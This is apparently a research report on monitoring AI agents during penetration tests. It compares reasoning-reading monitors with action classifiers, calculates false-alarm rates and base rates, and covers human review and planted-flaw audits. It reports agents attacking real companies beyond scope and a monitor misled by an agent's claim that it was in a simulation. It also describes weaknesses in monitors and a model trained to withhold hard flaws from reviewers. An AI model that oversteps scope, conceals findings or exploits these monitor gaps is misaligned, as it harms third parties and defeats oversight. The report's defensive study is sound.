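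Developers disagree about whether a monitor should read the agent's stated reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that misbehaving models often state openly what they are doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far less well than monitoring its reasoning. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before a classifier reads the record, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". Anthropic also has a monitor that reads the reasoning, and in September 2026 the company tried both the classifier and this monitor on the records of its own incidents.

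### Two monitors with different views of a run

The monitor that reads the reasoning works offline, reviewing records after the agent has acted. It is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it for unusually reckless behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document for security readers, describes two stages. Claude Opus 4.8 first reads what the agent received and wrote. A second stage then filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. At the time, the monitor read a quarter of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools, the group that included the cyber incidents.

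The auto-mode classifier, which checks actions before they take effect, runs on Sonnet 4.6 and sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

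### The same incidents, with and without the reasoning

Anthropic replayed three incidents through both monitors. The percentages are shares of the agent's actions that each monitor would have flagged or blocked.

| Incident | Offline monitor, reasoning shown | Offline monitor, reasoning removed | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | about 1% | about 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | about 50% during the attack | not reported | 55% |
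| Internal model attacks its target's neighbours | flagged, share not reported | no flags | 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor counted this as a reason to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic deleted the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about fifty times as many actions. This difference matters more when a monitor reads only a sample of the actions. The run took about 1,880 actions, so a monitor reading a random 0.2% would see about four. The chance of at least one flag would be about 4% at a flag rate of 1% and about 85% at a flag rate of 50%.

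In the internal model's run, by contrast, the stated reasoning seems to have helped. The offline monitor caught the run, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and said so. It may be hard to tell from the commands and their results alone that anyone was harmed. The admission also came late, as the model began attacking neighbouring machines at about action 772 and recognised a real company only at action 1,238. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of repeats, so a monitor that depends on such an admission may go a long time without one.

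Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the company was real, and the monitor flagged about half of its actions during the attack.

These results come from very few runs, and Anthropic does not report how often the offline monitor flags an exercise that stays in bounds. A monitor that flagged half of all hacking would also score 50% on the Mythos 5 run, but this one probably does not work that way, because it flagged nothing in the internal model's run, which was full of hacking, when it did not see the reasoning. The figures for auto mode are harder to compare with the others because its classifier uses a different model and instructions and does not see tool results. The clearest evidence, the offline monitor's change of verdict on Mythos 5, comes from a single run.

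### An exemption for exercises

Anthropic suggests that the 7% arose because the run resembled an ordinary exercise and so fell under auto mode's exemption. This fits the classifier's procedure, which is to check an action against the blocking rules, look for an exception, and then consider what the user authorised. Because the prompt set no scope, an attack on a nearby machine could easily pass for a step in the exercise.

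The other two agents did things few exercises call for, such as looking for a phone number or deleting a user's account, which may be why auto mode blocked more of their actions.

A block rate of 7% could still have cut the third attack short. Claude Code stops an agent after 20 refusals, consecutive or not. If auto mode had blocked 7% of the actions from 772 to 1,238, spread evenly, the agent would have reached that limit after about 290 of those actions. In Anthropic's limited reruns, the internal model also rarely resumed its attack after a refusal. But with one refusal about every 14 actions, an agent has time to break into a system between refusals, and Anthropic says that auto mode might not have reliably prevented harm.

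The exemption would be safer if it named the permitted machines instead of a kind of activity. The internal model's reasoning would also have been useful here. It described the neighbouring machines as targets set up for other competitors, and the organisers of the exercise could have said at once that this was false.

### Does the stated reason explain the conduct?

A chain of thought is good evidence of purpose only if the reason it gives drives the behaviour. Anthropic's reruns provide a check on this, because the researchers changed the facts that each model's stated reason depended on.

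Opus 4.7 said that the company was real and that the exercise entitled it to attack. In unaltered reruns, it acted against the company's systems 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%, as expected if the model already believed the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model's behaviour depended on permission, as its reasoning suggested, so the reasoning would have given a monitor accurate information about why the model acted.

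Mythos 5's stated reason explained its behaviour less well. Evidence that the system was real, presented just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of reruns in which it said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, this much doubt should have changed its behaviour.

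Other results are further reasons not to take Mythos 5's stated reasoning at face value. Fresh copies of the model judged that 79% of the tool results pointed to a real system, but during the incident the model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

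This does not prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its tools for interpreting the model's internal activations gave only weak signs of unstated doubt. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, separate whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning the model went through, from whether that reasoning is motivated, meaning that it works towards a conclusion chosen in advance. A faithful record of motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor without any deceit. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish that a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and that evidence of such detection does not establish faithfulness.

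Bad reasoning is also not by itself a sign of bad intent. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models solving school mathematics problems often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, and do so more often on harder problems, even though they have no reason to hide anything in that setting.

Questioning the agent can produce better evidence than its unprompted reasoning, if the questions are specific enough. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no such permission. The rules of engagement for a penetration test should record who authorised it and which systems it covers, so a monitor could ask the same questions and check the replies against that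 document.

### Evidence from other models

In a more controlled version of the comparison, Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, in behaviors such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and produced more arguments that it was following them.

An untrained copy of Llama monitored the answers, judging each one once with the reasoning and once without. In all five settings, training increased the number of violations that this monitor caught from the answer alone but approved when given the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 answers.

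Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once. They counted the cases in which the reasoning made the monitor's verdict worse but not those in which it corrected a mistake, so their figures don't show the net effect. Still, the difference between the two monitors may help to explain Anthropic's result. Gemini was more capable than the model it judged, whereas Opus 4.8 was less capable than the model it judged, as trusted monitors usually are.

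OpenAI's results, which cover a much larger set of tests, favour reading the agent's reasoning. OpenAI also found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own system in hindsight, and does not show how many ordinary ExploitGym runs the monitor would also have flagged.

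Some of the newest models are harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that, in OpenAI's tests, this means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Monitors that also saw the rest of the record still did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

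OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that its concern about evasion rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. An agent on a penetration test has no such instruction, so these tests are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it would do for a client. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

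Davies and Bearman report a milder version of the same trend at Google DeepMind, which found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Training on a model's chain of thought can teach the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but disclosed in August that some of its runs had done it by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company still assumes in its safety case that it will detect misalignment mainly through reasoning traces. The replay of the Mythos 5 run supports his objection, because the monitor reached the wrong verdict even though the trace was legible.

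### Scoring a run twice

An operator could score each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either score is above the threshold. This would have caught all three incidents, Mythos 5 by its actions and the internal model by its admission. Under this rule, the reasoning can make a run look more suspicious but never less. That seems reasonable, because an agent trying to continue has an obvious motive to excuse its conduct and little motive to invent an admission.

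The rule is a serious problem in security work because sanctioned attacks already look suspicious from the actions alone. An honest explanation, such as that the client permits password guessing on this server, would clear them. If explanations can never lower a score, every false alarm from the actions remains, and reading the reasoning can add more. If each version of the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs, the combination would flag between 5% and 10%. Reading the reasoning would be most useful in a penetration test if it could clear sanctioned attacks, but letting explanations lower the score is also how it failed with Mythos 5.

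The difference between the two scores may be more useful than either score alone. If the score falls sharply once the monitor reads the reasoning, the monitor is clearing the run because of the agent's explanation, and somebody should check whether that explanation is true. The check has to use evidence that the agent did not write. The client's scope shows whether an address is permitted, and a record of connections at the edge of the sandbox would have shown that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. A sanctioned attack with a true explanation would pass this check, though checking it would take some extra work.

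Anthropic describes auto mode as a complement to monitors that read an agent's reasoning, because auto mode blocks based on actions and can stop an agent that conceals its intentions, while those monitors can expose an agent whose actions look harmless. Anthropic now advises outside evaluators to monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity together.

### An experiment that could settle it

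No published comparison shows whether seeing the agent's reasoning helps a monitor, on balance, tell sanctioned attacks from violations. *ScopeJudge* came close, but its fullest level of context added the agent's reasoning and the complete tool results together, so either could have caused the small gain.

A better experiment would use runs in which professional testers had labelled every action as inside or outside a written scope. The same monitor, with the same instructions, would score each run three times, using the actions and results alone, the reasoning alone, and everything together. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report this kind of comparison for every major model, with at least one scenario involving biased reasoning. For security work, researchers would also need to set the threshold for each of the three versions so that all flagged the same share of sanctioned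 actions, say 1%, and then compare recall. Otherwise, one version could appear better only because it flagged more actions overall.

The agents would have to include some that reason as Mythos 5 did, because a monitor could do well on candid agents and still fail on these. They would also have to include agents assigned to commit sabotage, which Dreadnode's recordings lack. About 100 bad runs would usually be enough to distinguish 50% recall from 70%.

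If the reasoning improved recall for every kind of agent, operators should let the monitor read it and let a good explanation lower the score. If it helped with some agents and hurt with others, they should keep the two scores separate and accept the extra checks. Developers would need to repeat the experiment for each new model, since a result for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have carried over to GPT-6 Astra.

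## How many false alarms result, and who reviews them

A monitor that reads the client's scope will still flag some actions the client permitted. Each false alarm delays the agent or takes a person's time. *ScopeJudge* provides the best evidence on how many false alarms to expect.

### False-positive rates for a judge that reads the scope

Caldwell and colleagues report precision, recall and flag rate for each judge, but no false-positive rate. The rates below are calculations from their figures, not results that they published. False flags are a share (1 − precision) of all flags, and legitimate calls are a share (1 − base rate) of all calls, so

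false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate)

For GLM-5.2, given the client's request and the agent's earlier calls, this is 0.133 × 0.499 / 0.923, or about 7.2%. An average run has 49 calls, about 45 of them legitimate.

| Judge | Context | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Request and earlier calls | 87% | 7.2% | 3.3 |
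| GLM-5.2 | Full record | 86% | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Request | 94% | 12.5% | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Request | 91% | 19.1% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request | 81% | 9.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request, earlier calls and summarised results | 40% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General policy only | 25% | 1.4% | 0.6 |

Caldwell and colleagues recommend two set-ups. GLM-5.2 given earlier calls raises about three false alarms per run, and Opus 4.8 given the request alone raises about six. The judges with the lowest false-alarm rates miss most of the violations.

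Real tests can be longer. Dreadnode's GPT-4.1 agent averaged 138 tool calls in its practice network. If an agent made that many calls without leaving its scope, GLM-5.2 would raise about 10 false alarms and Opus 4.8 about 17. A firm that ran 100 such tests a week would have about 990 false alarms to review with GLM-5.2, or 1,730 with Opus 4.8. At a minute each, that is 17 or 29 hours of work.

A better model could remove only some of these alarms, because the testers who labelled the calls often disagreed about the scope. The same formula gives a false-positive rate of about 2% for a tester whose precision and recall are both 0.78, the testers' average F1 score.

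The calculated rates also leave out failed reviews. Caldwell and colleagues requested 195,880 verdicts and excluded the 0.7% that their software could not read. A live gate still has to handle a call when the verdict is unreadable, and refusing the call adds another interruption.

The rates could be lower on a client's network, because the test tasks tempted agents to cross a boundary, so many legitimate calls probably came close to it and were harder to judge than routine scanning. They could also be higher, because real scopes are often vaguer than the ones the researchers wrote.

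### Clearer permission and second reviewers

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors follow permission when the evidence for it is explicit. They placed each of 50 operations in four contexts, two that permitted it and two that did not. For example, issuing a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes the delegation. Three security experts all agreed on 186 of the 200 contexts, with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the testers in *ScopeJudge*.

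Two of the eight monitors tested made no mistakes on the 160 contexts in the test set. They wrongly denied none of the 80 permitted requests, but with a sample that small, their true rate of false denials could still be as high as about 4%. Three other monitors wrongly denied between 8 and 15 of the 80. The result suggests that a precise record of permission can prevent many false alarms, although none of the operations was a penetration test, and judging one operation is easier than following a run.

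Adding a second monitor that can veto approvals can greatly increase false alarms. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, 767 of them permitted. On its own, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. They then let a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, veto the first model's approvals. It blocked the one wrong approval but also refused another 171 permitted requests, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.3% to 23.6%. A second reviewer that could only clear flags would instead lower both false alarms and recall.

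Some of the blocks in their experiments happened because the monitor failed to give a usable answer. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, for a structured explanation with its verdict, it failed in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, and the software blocked the operation each time. In one run, this set-up stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks came from failed reviews. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. Forcing the model to use the right output format raised that to 71 in the same run and still let no forbidden operation through. An operator who sees many false alarms should therefore first check whether the monitor is returning usable answers.

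### The effect of rare violations

GLM-5.2's 50% precision depends on how often agents left their scope in *ScopeJudge*, which they did in 7.7% of calls. Caldwell and colleagues kept the rate at which violations arose in their tasks, but they had designed the tasks to tempt agents. They note that precision will change wherever violations are more or less common. The table shows how much it changes for three of the judges. It uses the earlier formula for precision, a form of Bayes' rule, and holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed.

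| Share of calls that are violations | GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | Opus 4.8, request | Sonnet 4.6, summarised results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 50% | 39% | 59% |
| 1% | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.18% |

If one call in a thousand is a violation, GLM-5.2 would catch 87 of the 100 violations in 100,000 calls and raise about 7,200 false alarms. A reviewer would read more than 80 false alarms for each violation caught. For half the alarms to be real violations at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%, about one eightieth of what it is now.

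### Five estimates of how often agents misbehave

The published counts of misbehaviour range from most runs to almost none.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ScopeJudge* | Calls outside the scope | 377 of 4,897 (7.7%) |
| AISI's exercise, July 2026 | Runs with an unsanctioned action online | 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| Anthropic's July review | Runs that broke into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |
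| Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 | Runs with a severely harmful action | 82% |
| The same exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Runs with a severely harmful action | 31% and 33% |

The 7.7% and the 8.2% aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of calls and the other a share of runs. Each of AISI's runs consisted of many actions, and only 19 actions in total were unsanctioned, so its rate per action was far below 7.7%. The rate also depended on the model, since Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents shared an account.

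Anthropic's figure of 6 in 141,006 is best read as a lower limit on how often things went wrong, because it covers only the most serious outcome, unauthorised access to a real organisation. It would not include an agent that scanned a stranger's machine and found nothing. The incident prompts set no scope, so nobody could have counted scope violations in those runs. The review also missed the January incident.

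The simulated exercise, by contrast, had no solution within its scope, and an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and that it does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they are not suitable inputs to Bayes' rule for predicting alarms in a client's test.

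The base rate is even lower per action than per run. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, about 260 of 2,070 actions, or an eighth, came after the agent found the real company. If one run in 23,500 went wrong, as in the July review, and an eighth of its actions were violations, the base rate would be about five in a million actions. At that rate, only about one in 15,000 of GLM-5.2's flags would be correct.

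No one appears to have published the base rate of violations in commercial penetration tests. It could be well below 7.7%, because an ordinary test usually offers a permitted way to make progress, and well above five in a million, because touching one wrong subdomain is a violation. As the base rate falls from 7.7% to five in a million, the same judge's precision falls from 50% to almost zero.

### What ordinary coding shows

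On ordinary work, Claude Code's auto mode has a much lower false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about one false alarm for every five 49-call runs, but it misses 17% of overreach. If one action in a thousand were a violation, 17% of the actions it blocked would be actual violations, compared with 1.2% for GLM-5.2.

Most of the difference comes from its second stage. Anthropic reports that the quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of actions, close to GLM-5.2's rate, and misses 6.6% of the overreach. The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some real overreach, which raises the miss rate to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

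A second stage might also help a monitor judge penetration tests, but auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate does not apply to security work. Anthropic says it does not use auto mode in its cyber evaluations because the flag rate there is too high.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the limits of the user's permission were easy to misread. Its 128 prompts were routine system administration requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each prompt permitted actions on certain targets, which sat next to similarly named targets belonging to other people or other tickets. An agent built on Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, a false-positive rate of 19.8%, and missed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, or 81.0%.

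One reason these figures are so much worse than Anthropic's is that auto mode lets an agent edit files in its project folder without a check by the classifier, on the grounds that a programmer can review and undo such edits. In this test the files in the folder controlled jobs and stored data, and the agent often edited them directly when it could not find the usual command. The classifier checked none of these 93 edits, 51 of which were unsafe. The unchecked edits explain only part of the gap, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it did check. Its false-positive rate on those 160 was 31.9%, higher than the overall rate, which had counted every edit as an action the classifier allowed.

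Ji and colleagues also used much harder test material. They put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic measured its 0.4% on ordinary work, where most actions are nowhere near a limit. They say that neither of their rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's. Half of their prompts concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, and the classifier flagged both permitted and forbidden actions more often in those cases. Its false-positive rate was 34.8% for high-impact targets and 9.2% for low-impact ones, but its miss rate for high-impact targets was still 74.7%, compared with 88.1% for low-impact ones.

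Overall, auto mode blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often, so a block was no evidence that the action was unsafe. The vendor's test with matched pairs had a similar result. But the rates differed between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones. When it was restarting services, auto mode blocked 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one by one and each retry counted separately.

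The classifier was also worse at catching precise mistakes than broad ones. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range, though Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains some of this difference. They suspect that the classifier reacts to the breadth of a command and does not check each target against what the user permitted. That would be a serious weakness in a penetration test, where a command can be as narrow as guessing one password on one payroll machine.

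Their test is relevant here because, as in a penetration test, the right and wrong actions differ mainly in their targets. But it involved no attacks, covered only one model, and used the April 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI safety, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how the false-positive rate changed, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from simply blocking more actions.

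### How well people review alarms

When a monitor is unsure, the usual remedy is to ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well that works. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

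The testers blocked six commands that auto mode allowed. If a person had also had to approve every action, the person and auto mode together would have caught 943 commands, an improvement of less than one percentage point over auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

When given only the request, Opus 4.8 flags 19% of calls, so a reviewer would receive 50 alarms in about 270 calls, or five or six average runs. GLM-5.2 would take about eight runs to produce 50 alarms.

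The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for professional security work. The testers were not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, and nearly every prompt they saw was harmless. A security tester who knows the client and finds that half the alarms are real has more reason to pay attention. If only one alarm in 80 were real, conditions would be much closer to the experiment's. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

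Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but users' behaviour also supports it. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Jing and colleagues note that people who get too many false denials may disable a monitor or grant wider permissions. Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) agrees that people cannot safely keep approving actions every few steps, but notes that auto mode still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

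Users look more closely at some requests than others, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. This is only indirect evidence, because a plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous, but it suggests that a client's representative would consider one question about a newly found subdomain more carefully than fifty questions about single commands.

Specialists also dismiss correct alarms. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had sometimes treated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. At OpenAI, the staff who investigated the port sweep in June decided that the run could continue. In both cases the reviewers had expertise and time that the paid testers lacked, so the quality of a decision depends on more than the number of alarms.

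### Screening in stages

Operators can give reviewers less to read by first filtering out most of the material with simple checks. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a scan for signs of internet access left 1.9%, or 9.2 million, for Claude to read.

The second stage had to be very accurate to leave few enough false alarms for people to review. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had about 92,000 to read. At one in 10,000, they would have had 920. Anthropic has not said how many reached a person. The search found all four known incidents, but a search with a recall of only about 50% could also have found all four, and Anthropic knew beforehand what such an incident looked like.

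The first stage worked because few offline exercises should involve a public address. In a test of a client's live systems, the equivalent first stage would list connections to addresses outside the test's scope.

OpenAI has reported a light review load for its own coding agents. Its monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or six or seven a day, according to IT Brief UK. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions. Although attacks are rare at the company, many of the alerts came from sanctioned attacks that staff staged to test the monitor. The monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, but this does not show how much both missed.

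### Blocking, pausing and logging

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after each one. Anthropic's auto mode blocks the action, tells the agent why, and lets it continue. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives tolerable, because each one requires only a single retry and the agent usually finds another way. Coding tasks often do allow another way, but in a penetration test the blocked exploit may have been the only permitted route, and agents without a permitted route tend to look for a forbidden one. A false alarm could therefore cause a real violation, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

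Refusals also accumulate toward auto mode's limit of 20. A perfectly obedient agent would reach that limit after about 160 legitimate calls at Opus 4.8's false-positive rate, about 280 at GLM-5.2's, and about 5,000 at auto mode's own rate on coding.

Ending a run at the first flag would require a far more accurate monitor. If GLM-5.2's false alarms were independent, only about one in 40 obedient runs of 49 calls would finish. They probably cluster around particular tasks and ambiguous rules, so more runs would finish, while others would set off many alarms. An operator could instead end runs only for connections to addresses that aren't permitted, and let the judge refuse individual actions.

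Pausing the agent lets a person decide whether to allow or block a doubtful call, but somebody has to be available. A penetration test that runs overnight may stop at the first such call and wait until morning. The agent may be partway through an exploit when it stops, leaving a client's system in an unusual state.

Logging for later review doesn't interrupt the work, and it lets the reviewer see the whole run. A long attack can then stand out even if the monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose GLM-5.2 had monitored the Opus 4.7 run with a written scope, and all of the last 260 actions were violations. At its usual rates, it would have flagged about 360 actions, compared with about 150 in a run of the same length with no violations. A single command that deleted a client's records would not stand out this way. If logging is the only safeguard, the harm has also already happened by the time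 anyone reads the log.

When monitoring misses something serious, the eventual pause can be much larger than one caused by a false alarm. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models. An operator should weigh the disruption from false alarms against the risk of stoppages like these.

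### The missing figures

Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for an agent monitor on real client engagements. *ScopeJudge* covers staged tasks, Anthropic's 0.4% figure is for coding, and vendors of automated penetration tests report what their agents find but not how often their controls wrongly stop those agents. There are also no public figures on how long a security reviewer takes to assess an alarm or how often the reviewer decides correctly.

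Measuring the false-positive rate would take fairly few tests. If a monitor flagged none of 3,000 legitimate calls, its true false-positive rate would very likely be below 0.1%. Twenty-two tests of 138 calls each would supply that many, though a firm should use more because errors within a test are related. Experts would have to label the calls, and clients would have to agree to the results being released.

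Measuring recall would take much more work. If one call in a thousand were a violation, a firm would need about 725 tests of the same length to collect 100 violations, and its experts would have to read all 100,000 calls to be sure of finding them. Researchers will probably have to keep measuring recall on staged tasks that tempt agents out of scope, and measure false alarms on real tasks.

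## Whether a monitor can catch sabotage that stays within scope

Even a perfect scope check would miss an agent that left a serious flaw out of its report. An agent could also stay within scope and write a fix that stops the demonstration attack but leaves the weakness in place, keep a login that the client let it create for the test, or pass its findings to someone else through a service the client allows.

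### A test of declared permissions

The developer who ran the matched-pair test in August 2026 also measured this blind spot. In a second experiment, each agent honestly declared which tools it was allowed to use, and the monitor looked for departures from the declaration. The false-positive rate on benign sessions fell from 41.7% to zero, but the share of harmful sessions that the monitor missed rose from 25.9% to 100% (54 of 54).

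In all 54 cases, the agent used declared tools to do harm. A check for departures flags only actions outside the permitted set, so it misses a harmful plan whose steps are all permitted, wherever the operator sets the threshold. The monitor caught and blocked nothing in this condition, so switching it off would have given the same two error rates.

The 100% follows from the choice of sessions, so it does not estimate how often sabotage would escape a scope check in practice. The declarations also covered only tools. A client's scope names targets and data as well, so checking against it would catch some harm that a list of tools lets through. The developer built both the monitor and the test, and nobody else appears to have repeated this experiment either.

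Declarations did help when an agent left the permitted set. The developer reconstructed three of Anthropic's incidents, all cases of overreach. The monitor contained 13 of 17 harmful steps when it had a declared boundary and none when it didn't. The developer puts little weight on these figures, having written both the reconstructions and the detectors from the same public reports. But the two results are consistent, and the developer concludes that operators must build the scope check separately from the detection of harmful behaviour.

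### Planted flaws

For narrow security tasks, the client can check the agent's results instead of its actions. Whatever the agent intended, the client can test whether an exploit works or whether a test account has been removed. Caldwell and colleagues found in *PentestJudge* that weaker, cheaper models could judge penetration tests run by stronger ones, and they suggest that checking such work may be easier than doing it. However, their judges could read everything the agent did, and that record may contain little evidence of a flaw the agent never mentioned.

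One way to find omissions is to plant flaws with known answers and see whether the agent reports them. Suppose a system has n serious flaws, k of them planted. The agent finds them all but conceals each one independently with probability p. It reports a given planted flaw with probability 1 − p and all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one planted flaw goes unreported is therefore

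1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5 of 20 serious flaws are planted and the agent conceals each with a probability of 20%, the chance that it conceals at least one planted flaw is 67%. The total number of flaws does not affect this result as long as the agent decides about each flaw separately. If the agent instead conceals exactly one flaw, chosen at random, the chance that it is a planted one is the number of planted flaws divided by the total, or 25%. If the agent can recognise the planted flaws, it can report all of them and conceal only real ones.

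Honest agents also miss flaws. The table assumes that honest and concealing agents both overlook 30% of serious flaws, and that concealing agents withhold 20% of the serious flaws they find.

| Planted flaws | Conceals 20%, overlooks none | Honest, overlooks 30% | Overlooks 30%, conceals 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 3 | 49% | 66% | 82% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | over 99% |

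*Chance that at least one planted flaw goes unreported*

If a client plants five flaws and the agent's report omits at least one, that is very weak evidence of concealment. A client who had thought that one agent in 100 was concealing flaws should raise that estimate only to about 1.1 in 100. Counting the omissions is more informative, because an honest agent omits 30% of the planted flaws on average and a concealing agent omits 44%. Even so, the client would need to plant about 70 flaws to catch 80% of concealing agents while wrongly accusing 5% of honest ones. It would also need to know beforehand what share of flaws honest agents miss.

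An agent that conceals every flaw it finds is much easier to detect. If an honest agent has a 30% chance of missing each planted flaw, and its misses are independent, it would overlook all five only about once in 400 tests.

The difficulty of the planted flaws matters as much as their number. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold only the kinds of flaw that a weaker reviewer tends to miss. They tested it on short C and C++ snippets, each with one known flaw.

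| Model | Easy flaws reported | Hard flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reviewer | 91% | 8% |
| Original strong model | 98% | 71% |
| Strong model trained to withhold | 93% | 0% |

A client who planted only flaws that its own reviewer could find would have seen a normal-looking score of 93%. The trained model revealed none of the hard flaws in ten rounds of questioning by the weaker reviewer. But it named them in its chain of thought about as often as the original model did, so a monitor with access to the reasoning could have exposed it. Finke and colleagues deliberately trained the model to withhold specific categories of flaws, so their results show what such a model could get past but do not measure how often ordinary models conceal flaws.

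Whoever plants a flaw already knows about it, so it can be harder to find than any flaw the client's reviewers would catch. However, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), which traces the technique to work by Mills in 1972, warns that planted errors often differ from natural ones. The method has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain but poor estimates for difficult ones, which are the ones a careful saboteur would withhold.

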